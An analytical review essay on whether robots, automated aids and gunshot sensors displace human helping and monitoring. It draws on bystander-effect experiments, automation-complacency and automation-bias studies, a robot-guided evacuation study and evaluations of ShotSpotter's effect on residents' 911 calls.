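| Alone | 72 | 82.5% |
| Bobby watching only | 70 | 83.1% |
| Bobby able to act | 62 | 65.6% |

An observing Bobby made no detectable difference to either measure, which matches the result with the fenced-in children. A companion who can't do the job does not reduce action, but one who can may. As in the balloon game, the fall in action is hard to interpret, because players did best by stopping the circle late, which is when Bobby stepped in. Because Bobby was set to act on 30% of trials, a 17-point drop could occur even if people were as willing to act as before. Le and colleagues do not report how often the circle turned red, so a calculation like the one for Cozmo is not possible.

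The rules for excluding data may have hidden some displacement. The researchers left out anyone who acted on fewer than 8 of the 24 trials in a condition, on the grounds that such players were not paying attention. But some of them may have been leaving nearly everything to Bobby, which would make them the most relevant players to the question of displacement. This excluded only six players in the first experiment and one in the second, so including them would not have changed the averages much.

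The researchers also measured agency indirectly, using an effect called temporal binding. When people cause something deliberately, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. In the game, a tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour up to about a second later. Players then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted.

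In the first experiment, participants' estimates averaged 110% of the true interval when they watched the circle stop by itself, 98% when they stopped it alone and 91% when they stopped it with Bobby able to act. By this measure, Bobby strengthened people's sense of agency, even though they rated their control lower. Le and colleagues suggest that the two measures reflect different processes. A player alone has to press the key to avoid the worst result, whereas a player with Bobby could have left the key alone but chose to press it. Earlier research had linked having a choice to stronger binding.

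The timing result is less secure than the ratings. The difference between playing alone and playing with Bobby was small in both experiments, and the researchers describe the statistical support in the first as anecdotal. In the second, the estimates when Bobby only watched fell between those for playing alone and playing with Bobby, and did not differ significantly from either. Psychologists also disagree about what temporal binding measures, because some experiments have found it for events that nobody intended.

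### Why a rating of control is not a rate of helping

PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* reported the Bobby study under a headline that goes well beyond the study's findings. The bystander effect is a fall in helping, but both research groups compared ratings of control mainly for trials in which the player had acted. The lower ratings therefore came from people who did step in, and they do not measure how those who held back felt before deciding. A nurse who feels slightly less in charge because a robot is present may still respond to a collapse just as fast.

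The experiments also found no consistent link between how often people acted and how much control they reported. With the old pump, players left more than a third of trials to the device but reported no detectable loss of control. In the Bobby experiments, people who acted more often did not give reliably higher or lower ratings than those who acted less. A reduced sense of agency might still make people less inclined to help next time, and Ciardo and colleagues suggest it could contribute to diffusion of responsibility. But players rated their control only after seeing how many points they had lost in each trial. To establish the link, researchers would have to show that a fall in felt control predicts a later failure to act.

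Ciardo and colleagues nevertheless recommend that robots in emergencies be able to detect the problem and act on their own, because the people around them may not act fast enough. That may be good advice for other reasons, but a difference of about a quarter of a point on an eight-point scale does little to support it.

### Flagging abuse after a moderator has acted

The closest thing to a test with real bystanders comes from social media, where users who see abuse can flag it for removal. *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?* (Bhandari, Ozanne et al., 2021) reports a two-day experiment on a realistic imitation of a social network. Participants saw a harassing comment that appeared to have been flagged already. Depending on the condition, the site said that other users had flagged it, said that an automated AI system had, or did not identify the source. Participants later saw another harassing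 comment that nobody had dealt with, and the researchers recorded whether they flagged it.

People were less likely to flag the second comment if the site had named the source of the earlier flag. The researchers think that participants who knew who was moderating felt their own efforts weren't needed. This result is closer to displacement than anything in the balloon game, because the participants had no duty to report abuse, somebody appeared to be suffering it, and the study measured an action rather than a feeling.

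However, every condition in the experiment included some moderation. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, which covers a companion paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that nearly 400 people took part in six conditions, which paired three sources of moderation with either a clear or an ambiguous insult. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a platform reveals who its moderators are, but not whether people flag less on a moderated platform than on an unmoderated one. The inhibiting effect also applied to named sources in general, human as well as automated.

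Whether a flag came from another user or the AI did affect participants' later flagging, but only indirectly, by changing what they took to be normal behaviour on the site. A plausible reason is that a flag from another user is evidence that people there object to harassment, while a flag from an algorithm is evidence only that the company has installed one. If so, an automated helper could displace human action by removing some of the examples from which people learn that intervening is expected.

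People's beliefs about the moderator may also matter. In the companion paper, *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) examined how the visibility of the moderator and the ambiguity of the comment affected participants' trust in the system and their sense of its accountability. Users who doubt an algorithm's judgement have a reason to keep flagging comments, and a platform would weaken that reason by persuading them to trust the algorithm.

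### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that stages an emergency for a human victim with a robot or an AI system as the other bystander. *The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction* (Liu, Korbanka and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 401 and 616 participants, in which a robot needed help. People were less likely to help the robot when bystanders were present, and the effect was about as strong as for a human victim. The study bears on whether people extend their usual habits of helping to machines, which they could do even if a robot's presence did not discourage anyone from helping a person.

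The participants did not actually help anyone, either. A reviewer on PREreview pointed out that both experiments took place online and that people in the first had to imagine walking through an institute's corridors to an appointment. The experiments therefore measured what people said they would do, and the seizure experiment gave reason to distrust such statements.

The studies with human bystanders suggest how to run the missing test. A participant would overhear somebody collapse in the next room, either alone or with a robot beside her. The robot would be either switched on and able to phone for help, or visibly unplugged and as unable to help as the children behind the cardboard wall. If only the working robot reduced helping, the cause would be its ability to act. The researchers would also have to make the working robot fail sometimes, because whether the victim is worse off depends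 on what participants do then. Comparing a silent failure with an obvious one would show whether people wait for the machine and then take over, as the pump players seem to have done.

### Cameras that make people feel seen

A machine can also make people more likely to help if it makes them feel that others can see what they do. In *Be aware to care* (2012), Van Bommel, Van Prooijen and colleagues had participants read messages from people seeking support in an online forum and varied how many others were present. When they added cues that made participants aware that they were visible, such as a camera, the bystander effect reversed, and people helped more when others were present. Answering a distressed stranger's message takes little courage, though, and the team acknowledged the limits of an online set-up, according to The Psychologist.

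Their next study, *Intervene to be seen* (Van Bommel, Van Prooijen and colleagues, 2014), took place in a physical room. Participants, either alone or with two other bystanders, watched an actor steal money. They believed the actor was another participant, and for some of them a security camera was present. Pacific Standard quotes the team's finding that the camera increased intervention when other bystanders were present, which is when people are otherwise least likely to help.

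Among witnesses who had company, the wish to look good, or to avoid looking bad, seems to have outweighed any temptation to leave the theft to the security camera on the assumption that a guard would see it or that the recording would identify the thief. *When on camera, passive onlooker comes to the rescue*, a summary by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, also treats reputation as an important factor.

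Bobby also watched the players but had no such effect, as they acted in 83.1% of trials while it watched and 82.5% alone. The obvious difference is that a camera suggests a person is watching or will watch later, while being seen by an emoji doesn't affect anyone's reputation. The circle game also gave players no chance to look brave or kind. The children with fenced-in companions did not help more than those who were alone, but 19 out of 20 helped in each group, which left almost no room for an increase.

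Many real machines both record a witness and do part of what she could do to help. A camera with software that detects violence and alerts the police is one example. The experiments so far have varied one of these influences at a time. Van Bommel's camera could not summon anybody, and neither Cozmo nor Bobby gave people a human audience. How a witness responds to a device that does both may depend on the wording of the sign beneath it, since "Recording in progress" draws attention to her own conduct and "Police are alerted automatically" implies that the call will be made without her.

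## What happens to watching when a machine watches too

A sign under a camera may influence a passer-by, but the guard watching the video feed already knows that responding is his job. If software also scans the feed for violence, he may be looking elsewhere when it misses a fight. In most experiments on this problem, researchers gave students and other volunteers the job of watching for an hour or two.

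### How a watcher stops checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias together. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. They explain both complacency and bias largely by where people direct their attention.

Their account begins with someone who has several tasks at once, one of which a machine also handles. The machine works well for a while. Whenever she checks it and finds nothing wrong, the check seems wasted, and it takes time from the tasks only she can do, so she looks at the machine's task less often and at the others more. Eventually the machine misses something while her attention is elsewhere, and she misses it too.

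Someone who skips a check because a machine is also watching usually doesn't find out when the machine misses a fault, since the check is how she would have found it. Unless the fault causes visible damage, the machine still seems to her never to fail. People normally correct bad habits by noticing their mistakes, but she doesn't see most of the mistakes this habit causes.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports this shift of attention in an experiment with 24 young adults. They did three simulated flight tasks: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, watching meters and managing fuel. When the computer took over the meters or the fuel, people got better at centring the target. They noticed only 25% to 50% of small irregularities in whichever task the computer was doing. The improvement in centring mostly faded with practice,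 and people performed no worse when they took a task back after ten minutes. The shift of attention had done no harm, but the computer had not yet failed at anything important.

### The green light that stayed on

In their next experiment, the researchers made the computer miss some faults. Another 24 adults centred the target and managed the fuel by hand while the computer monitored four meters. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the pointers drifted out of its normal range. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green light marked "OK" stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers had told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

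The computer always caught 14 of the 16 faults for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes, so its average reliability was the same across the constant and varying conditions.

People whose computer varied in reliability soon detected more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose computer was equally reliable throughout continued to detect few. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which appears to include the same experiment, reports that the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. It also describes a version in which watching the meters was the only task, and there people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's reliability varied. People therefore seem to become complacent when they have competing work as well as a machine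 to rely on.

Parasuraman's group had predicted the effect of varying reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people can form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and then stop revising it. A computer that performs consistently encourages this, even if it performs badly. Simple learning may be enough to produce the pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a neural network model of human performance that reproduces both complacency and the effect of varying reliability.

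For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring to imitate a complete breakdown. People who were used to constant reliability improved but still caught fewer faults than the others.

The green light shows how a machine's silence comes to be taken as a sign of safety. Most real machines have an equivalent, such as a dashboard with no warnings on it or a bedside monitor that isn't beeping. Usually the inference is sound. Suppose that a fault is present with probability f, and that the machine flags a share q of all faults and never raises a false alarm. If the machine is silent, the chance that there is a fault anyway is

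f(1 − q) / (1 − fq)

With f at 10% and q at 94%, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 0.7% if the machine stays silent. But a machine is silent whether everything is fine, it has missed something, or it has stopped working. In the last case, q is zero and the silence carries no information.

### Missing what the aid missed, and obeying it when it was wrong

People who rely on an automated aid can make two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem that the aid did not flag, and a commission error is following the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that measured both. In it, 80 students flew simulated flights in which they had to keep a target centred and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft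 passed a marker on a map.

Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it was imperfect and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. In the earlier formula's terms, the chance that a person acts was 97% with no machine (p) and 59% when the machine had failed (h), although Skitka's own discussion gives the second figure as 65%. Both groups faced the same events, so differences in how hard the events were to notice cannot explain the gap.

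Commission errors were even more common. Students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, and 23% followed all six. Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, as the scores by type of event show.

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly, with aid | Handled correctly, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
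| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 in the last column is that group's total minus its other scores. For events the aid did not flag, Skitka counted any response, even the wrong button, as noticing.

With the aid, people handled about eleven more events correctly when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. At these rates, an aid that failed on 20% of events instead of 12% would have been no better than no aid, assuming people relied on it just as much. According to NASA slides, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

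Students may have made commission errors because they saw the gauges but trusted the aid more, or because they didn't look at the gauges. To find out, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and varied these figures over 18 decisions. The students averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). When one source was more reliable, most students followed it.

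Skitka concludes that students in the flight simulation had failed to check the gauges. If so, commission errors come from the same neglect as omission errors. The evidence is indirect, though, because someone reading a scenario at a desk has time to compare two numbers, while someone using a joystick may see a contradiction and still follow the aid.

### Following a robot away from the exit signs

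People without an assigned duty also follow a machine's bad advice. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment, led by Paul Robinette, in which 42 volunteers followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. On the way, the robot led some of them into the wrong room and went round in circles. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

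The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs. According to Georgia Tech, all of the volunteers followed the robot's instructions, however badly it had performed before. They questioned it only if it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

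Robinette's team suggests that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, add that people may feel they can share the blame with a robot if things turn out badly. A simpler explanation is that following the robot was reasonable for someone who did not know the building, because there was smoke in the hallway the volunteers had come through and the robot was pointing another way. Volunteers at a university may also assume that a robot provided by the researchers is safe to follow. These explanations fit the blocked room less well.

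In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The robot's influence may also depend on its being the only guide. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulated evacuation in which groups of people ran towards a different exit from the robot's, and most participants followed the crowd. So in a busy building, other people's behaviour may influence evacuees more than the robot's does, just as other people's behaviour influenced participants in the smoke-filled room experiment of the 1960s.

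*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that evacuees who expect a robot may wait for it, or for some sign of it, before they start to leave. That delay would be dangerous even if the robot eventually came and worked perfectly. Nobody had shown this happening, but it would be a clear case of a robot displacing human action.

### Whether a second watcher helps

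Skitka found that pairs of people did not do significantly better than individuals on either omission or commission errors. The study compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all of whom had the aid. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events the aid did not flag, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of such events independently, both would miss the same one only about 10% of the time. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced only commission errors.

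However, the second student in each pair, the "co-pilot", was also busy with 75 multiplication problems and had to rely on the pilot to press the buttons. Complacency depends on competing tasks, so Skitka's design may have made both students complacent. Real co-pilots are also busy, and Skitka reports that a parallel study with professional pilots found automation bias in two-person crews, although that study had no lone pilots for comparison.

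People working in pairs are also prone to social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than they would alone. It tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague performs well and when one person's work duplicates another's. All of these are likely when one person double-checks another's work. In a 2022 study by Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, people who inspected chemical products after a nearly faultless colleague checked less over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

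Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked whether the same happens when the first inspector is a robot. They had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, which took about 90 minutes. Half the students worked alone. The others were told that they were double-checking the work of Panda, an industrial robotic arm. They had seen Panda appear to photograph the boards, but it inspected nothing, and the researchers had placed the red marks attributed to it.

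Every defect on the first 240 boards carried a mark. On the last 80, the robot, Panda, "missed" five defects. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

The evidence for this result is weaker than often claimed. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Less effort is also only one possible explanation. Before the last block, the students who worked alone had already had 72 defects to find, while those with Panda had seen no unmarked defects. The Panda group therefore had less practice at finding defects themselves and less reason to expect unmarked ones.

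The robot team also caught more defects. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects and people added 3.3, so the team caught about 98%, assuming nobody removed a correct mark. Students working alone caught about 80%. The robot displaced some human detection but still raised the total, because it missed only five defects itself.

### Looking but not seeing

Cymek and her colleagues expected people to search less of each board when they worked with the robot. To measure this, they blurred the pictures so that students had to move a small clear window over a board to inspect it. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the board area and sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11. There was no detectable difference between the groups in area searched or time spent, but students with the robot found fewer of the unmarked defects.

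Cymek and colleagues describe this as looking but not seeing. A person makes the movements of a search but thinks less about what comes into view. They cite a 2012 experiment by Manzey and others in which people using an automated assistant called up the information that would have revealed its error but did not notice the error. Afterwards, they did not know what the information had been. In a 2007 study by Nadine Sarter and others, most of the airline pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

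A manager can count how many boards an inspector opens or how long a guard faces the screen, but both figures can be perfect even when the person takes in very little. Asking participants would not have revealed this in Cymek's experiment either, because both groups said they had tried hard, done well and felt responsible for the task.

That last answer suggests that reminding people of their duty may achieve little. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied people choosing between job applicants with the help of an AI system. Participants checked its recommendations more if they had read about possible system errors, but not if they had read about their own responsibility. But in Skitka's questionnaires, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" had made more errors of both kinds. They answered after the flights, though, so they may have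 been explaining their performance to themselves.

### Is checking less simply sensible?

The engineers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that much of what researchers call complacency may be good judgement. Someone watching several things has to divide her attention, and she does best to give little of it to a source that rarely goes wrong. Even an ideal watcher will miss some faults because she cannot look everywhere at once, so a missed fault does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal watcher would have checked and show that the real one checked less.

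In an experiment by Ullrich and colleagues, 110 people imagined being on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, they could go on a day trip with no way to phone or make a dull drive to a village to check on the feeding. They checked less often as the robot kept working. In the fourth week it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if its owner had gone on the trips. Three weeks of successful feeding are evidence that a robot works, and each check used up a day of the holiday, so the researchers' term for this, overtrust, may not fit. Whether people checked too little depends on how likely a failure was and how much they valued the cat, and we can't tell either from the outcome.

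Some results from the flight experiments are harder to explain as good judgement. When the computer caught nine of the 16 faults in each ten-minute period, it left seven for the person to find, compared with two when it caught 14. An ideal watcher should check the meters more often when there are seven left to find. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how well people detected the faults the computer missed, though each group was very small.

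People also seem to have gained little by skipping checks. If someone neglects the meters to do something more valuable, her other work should improve. Yet participants whose computer was constant were no better at centring the target or managing fuel than those whose computer varied, who caught far more faults. Skitka likewise found no significant improvement in centring the target when students had the aid. It may still be rational to check a varying machine more often, since its past performance is a poorer guide to the next ten minutes, but the constant group could apparently have caught more faults without doing measurably worse at its other tasks.

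Skitka's students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. The more often students thought it gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors they made, as the rational account predicts. (One sentence in Skitka's summary states the opposite, but her correlations are clear.) But on average, students believed the aid failed to announce almost one event in five, and they still missed 41% of the events it did fail to announce.

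Looking without seeing is the hardest finding for Moray and Inagaki to explain, because their argument concerns how often a person should look. The students who inspected boards after Panda looked as much as the others and for as long, so they missed more without saving any time. A defender of the rational account could answer that the students saved effort by concentrating less. To test this, researchers would need to measure mental effort directly, and Cymek and colleagues suggest doing so by recording brain activity.

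Even if the rational account is right, it concerns whether watchers use their attention well, and the person who needs help may have different interests, like the outside victim in the volunteer's dilemma. A guard who divides his attention perfectly between 40 screens will sometimes miss an assault that the software has also missed. In that case, the victim would be helped by fewer screens rather than by a more diligent guard.

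## Calling the police when sensors report gunfire

A resident who hears gunfire, unlike a guard, has no duty to report it. More than 150 American cities and law enforcement agencies have used microphones that can detect gunfire and alert the police automatically. Police records show how many people called before and after the microphones were installed, so these installations provide a closer test than any laboratory study of whether automatic alerts replace calls from people.

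### From the gunshot to the patrol car

The best-known system is ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking. Its microphones are mounted on lamp posts and buildings, and it locates a shot by comparing when the sound reached each one. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone 170 metres farther from the gun picks up the shot half a second later. The delay between any two microphones places the gun somewhere on a curve on the map, and the curves from several pairs cross where it was fired.

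Software discards noises that are unlikely to be gunfire. A reviewer at the company checks the rest and, if a noise seems to be a shot, sends the police the time, location and number of shots. In Durham, North Carolina, 93% of alerts went out within a minute, straight to the computers in patrol cars, according to Cook and Soliman's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024).

The system is unlikely to detect shots fired indoors, in a vehicle or with a silencer, and reviewers sometimes reject real gunfire. Type Investigations (2024) found that the system routinely missed shootings inside its Chicago coverage area. Residents can't tell which shots it has missed.

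### A year of calls in Durham

Durham ran ShotSpotter for a year from December 2022 in a three-square-mile area with a lot of gun violence. Cook and Soliman compared that year's reports of gunfire with the previous year's, in the sensor area and in the rest of the city. They counted residents' calls separately from reports that came mostly from police officers on patrol.

| Reports of gunfire | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
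|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, sensor area | 638 | 563 | −11.8% |
| Residents, rest of city | 2,049 | 2,005 | −2.1% |
| Officers, sensor area | 105 | 58 | −45% |
| Officers, rest of city | 179 | 156 | −13% |

If residents' calls had fallen only as much in the sensor area as elsewhere, there would have been about 624. The actual number was 61 lower, a difference of 10%. A chi-square test on the four counts gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the gap may be due to chance. Gunfire may also have declined more in the sensor area. Cook and Soliman see no clear indication that residents had become less willing to call, but they say there may have been a small reduction.

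The drop among officers, who are duty-holders, was much larger and is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.02). Cook and Soliman presume that the alerts often made an officer's own report unnecessary. An officer who sees an alert knows that the dispatcher has it too and has no need to repeat it, whereas a resident who decides not to phone is only guessing that the microphones picked up the shot. The larger displacement in Durham was therefore probably the less harmful one.

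Even if the sensors caused all 61 missing calls, the police almost certainly learned of more shootings overall. The sensors produced 825 alerts about incidents that nobody phoned in, and officers confirmed 73 of these as shootings. In the worst case, all 61 missing calls would have been about gunfire that the sensors missed. About 28% of the calls without a matching alert led to a confirmed shooting, so the missing calls would have led to about 17 confirmed shootings, compared with 73 from the alerts.

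The margin is much smaller for shootings that hit someone. About 6% of the calls without an alert concerned a wounded or dead victim, so in the same worst case about four of these reports would be lost, while the sensors added only two. Whether the sensors made it more likely that someone reported a victim depends on which calls went missing.

### Why people still call when somebody is shot

The missing calls were probably not typical ones, because people in Durham were far more likely to phone about serious incidents.

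| Incidents in the sensor area | Number | Drew a call | Drew an alert | Share of alerts with a matching call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody wounded or killed | 52 | 50 | 26 | 92% |
| Confirmed shooting, nobody hit | 230 | 159 | 143 | 50% |
| Unconfirmed | 1,165 | 413 | 870 | 14% |

Suppose residents would have called about the same 50 shootings with victims without the sensors. By the total-response formula, sensors that catch half of such shootings raise the total response only if residents still report more than 92% of the ones the sensors miss. The sensors added two reports, so two fewer calls about the 26 shootings they missed would have cancelled the gain. For confirmed shootings that hit nobody, the call rate for missed cases could have fallen from 69% to 18% before the total response fell.

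Someone called the police about all 26 of the shootings with victims that the sensors missed, but these figures probably leave out any shooting that led to neither a call nor an alert. The 26 that the sensors detected are a fairer sample, and someone called about 24 of them. Chicago's figures are similar. Police there gave aid to 143 victims after alerts in the first eight months of 2024, and only seven of those cases had no matching 911 call, according to CBS News' *Many Chicago aldermen decry pending removal of ShotSpotter gun detection tech*.

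Serious shootings are often easier to recognise. In Durham, each additional shot, up to ten, raised the chance of a 911 call by 5.9 percentage points. Almost half of the alerts recorded a single shot, which a resident could easily mistake for a firework. The callers may also include victims and their friends, who are unlikely to rely on a sensor to alert the police.

An alert also can't do everything a call can, because a microphone can't detect a wound. Chicago never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). Someone who sees a person bleeding therefore still has a reason to phone. This fits Fischer and colleagues' finding that the bystander effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies, although they studied human bystanders rather than sensors.

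Some of the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed shootings may arise because callers can tell officers where to look for evidence. Cook and Soliman also give no calling rate by severity for the year before the sensors, so calling could have fallen slightly even for the worst cases. The fall can't have been large, because only two of the 52 shootings with victims went without a call.

In one of those two, on 6 May 2023, officers responding to the alert stopped a private car carrying the victim. He was treated in hospital and survived. Nobody had phoned, but somebody was already helping him, and call records do not capture this kind of help.

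Sensors can also help by bringing the police sooner. The median response time fell by 74 seconds more in the sensor area than in the rest of Durham. In July 2023, officers reached a man with life-threatening wounds less than four minutes after he was shot, and they stopped the bleeding. A resident called 911, but not until 47 seconds after the first alert. Cook and Soliman think it plausible, though uncertain, that the earlier alert saved his life.

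### Fewer calls, or less gunfire?

Calls fell more in other cities than in Durham. In *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025), gunfire calls from the three sensor zones in Fayetteville, North Carolina, fell from 307 to 194 over 18 months, while calls from the rest of the city fell from 3,581 to 2,858. By the calculation used for Durham, the sensor zones had about 51 fewer calls than expected, a shortfall of 21%. The difference between the sensor zones and the rest of the city was statistically significant (p = 0.016).

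Gettleman and Kendall do not conclude that the sensors caused the difference, because gunfire itself may have declined. But they also report that recorded gun crime fell across the city while staying relatively stable in the sensor zones, which weakens that explanation. The trend in the zones is uncertain because they had only about two recorded incidents a month. The data also excluded calls marked as duplicates. If dispatchers marked some calls that way because an alert had already come in, part of the drop is only a change in record-keeping.

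The first gunfire sensors in St. Louis went live in 2008. Residents' reports of gunfire and shootings fell significantly in the neighbourhoods with sensors, but crime did not, according to *Neighborhood*, a summary by the research centre CEBCP of a 2021 study by Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn. Mares and Blackburn suggest that people may have stopped phoning about less serious gunfire. That would be displacement, in the kind of case where Durham's figures suggest it does the least harm.

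Calls can fall because there is less gunfire, because people report a smaller share of it, or both. Suppose people report 40 of 100 incidents. If calls then drop by 30%, to 28, there may have been 70 incidents with the same 40% reporting rate, or 100 incidents with a reporting rate of 28%. The call records would be the same whether the sensors had reduced gunfire or displaced human reporting.

If residents stop phoning because sensors report gunfire, researchers who use calls to measure gun violence would count the change as a fall in crime. Piza, Hatten and colleagues (2024), in *Gunshot detection technology effect on gun violence in Kansas City, Missouri*, found fewer calls about shots fired in the sensor area but no change in shootings, gun assaults or armed robberies. They suggest that police forces wanting to reduce unauthorised gunfire might consider buying the technology. That advice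 makes sense only if the fall in calls reflects less gunfire. It might, because sensors could deter people from firing into the air without deterring anyone from firing at an enemy, but the results would look the same if residents had merely stopped phoning.

The evidence from Chicago points the other way. In *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024) compared police districts that received sensors to a weighted mix of other areas chosen to resemble them. They followed 11 phases of expansion between 2012 and 2018, from about 3 to almost 137 square miles, and found no effect on calls about shots fired. More gunfire could have hidden a fall in reporting, but the simpler explanation is that neither changed much. Most of the other figures below come from their review of earlier research.

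| City | Gunfire calls, relative to comparison areas | Gun crimes with victims |
|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | 45% lower | 46% fewer gun assaults |
| St. Louis | About 30% lower | No reduction in violent crime |
| Kansas City | 22% lower | No detectable change |
| Fayetteville | 21% lower | Not compared |
| Durham | 10% lower | Too few to tell |
| Chicago | No detectable change | No detectable change |

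In Cincinnati, calls and gun assaults fell by almost the same proportion, so less gunfire could explain the whole drop in calls. Displacement is more plausible in St. Louis and Kansas City. Connealy and colleagues note that sensors were associated with more calls about shootings in Denver, Milwaukee and Richmond, California. Perhaps people who see the police respond to gunfire are more inclined to report it. Because the results differ in direction across cities, displacement can't be a general consequence of installing sensors, though it may occur in some places.

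The largest reported drop was in Pittsburgh, where 911 calls about gunfire fell to half their 2014 level after the city deployed ShotSpotter, according to the Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025). The report also has the weakest comparison, because it includes no area without sensors and so can't separate displacement from other trends. Less gun violence doesn't obviously explain the drop, since TribLive reports that the controller's office found no apparent reduction in gunshot injuries.

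SoundThinking's own interpretation of the Pittsburgh figure implies displacement. *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, by the company's chief executive, says the figure means that ShotSpotter is the only source of notification for half of the incidents that used to generate calls. The company presents this as a benefit, but if its interpretation is right, the police would now hear nothing about these incidents whenever the sensors failed.

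The economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac estimate that only 12% of gunfire in Washington and Oakland leads to a 911 call. They used sensors to count the gunfire, so their estimate covers only periods when sensors were already running. It doesn't show how often people would call without sensors, though supporters of sensors often cite it to argue that people rarely report gunfire anyway. Any false alarms would also make the calling rate look lower than it is.

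Switching sensors off would be a better test. If residents had been relying on the sensors to report gunfire, they should call the police more often once they know the sensors are off. The St. Louis system was shut down from July to October 2016, but CEBCP does not say whether residents called more often during those months.

Chicago shut down ShotSpotter in September 2024 after a long public dispute, so many residents probably knew about it. However, the city's police data did not always distinguish sensor alerts from 911 calls about gunfire, WTTW News reports. The city may get another chance to measure the effect. On 18 November 2026, the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). If the city records residents' calls separately from sensor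 alerts before and after the new sensors go live, researchers could see whether residents call less.

### What the alerts cost people with other emergencies

The total-response formula counts only the emergency the machine is meant to detect. Gunshot sensors can also affect people with unrelated emergencies, because every alert sends out police officers who could be needed elsewhere. In Durham, officers found evidence of a shooting after only 9% of the alerts that had no matching call. A randomised trial of a different system in Philadelphia produced 259% more gunshot notifications but no significant increase in the number police could substantiate, according to POP Center's *Studies Exploring Acoustic Gunshot Detection Systems' Efficacy to Reduce Gun Violence*.

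In Chicago, sensors led to about 70 dispatches a day, which together took up roughly 75 hours of officers' time. Twelve of the city's 22 police districts received the sensors at different times. In a draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) used this to compare how response times to the most urgent 911 calls changed in districts that had just received the sensors and in those that had not. With the sensors, dispatchers took about a minute (23%) longer to find an available officer, and officers took about two minutes (13%) longer to arrive. The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as one would expect if alerts were keeping officers busy.

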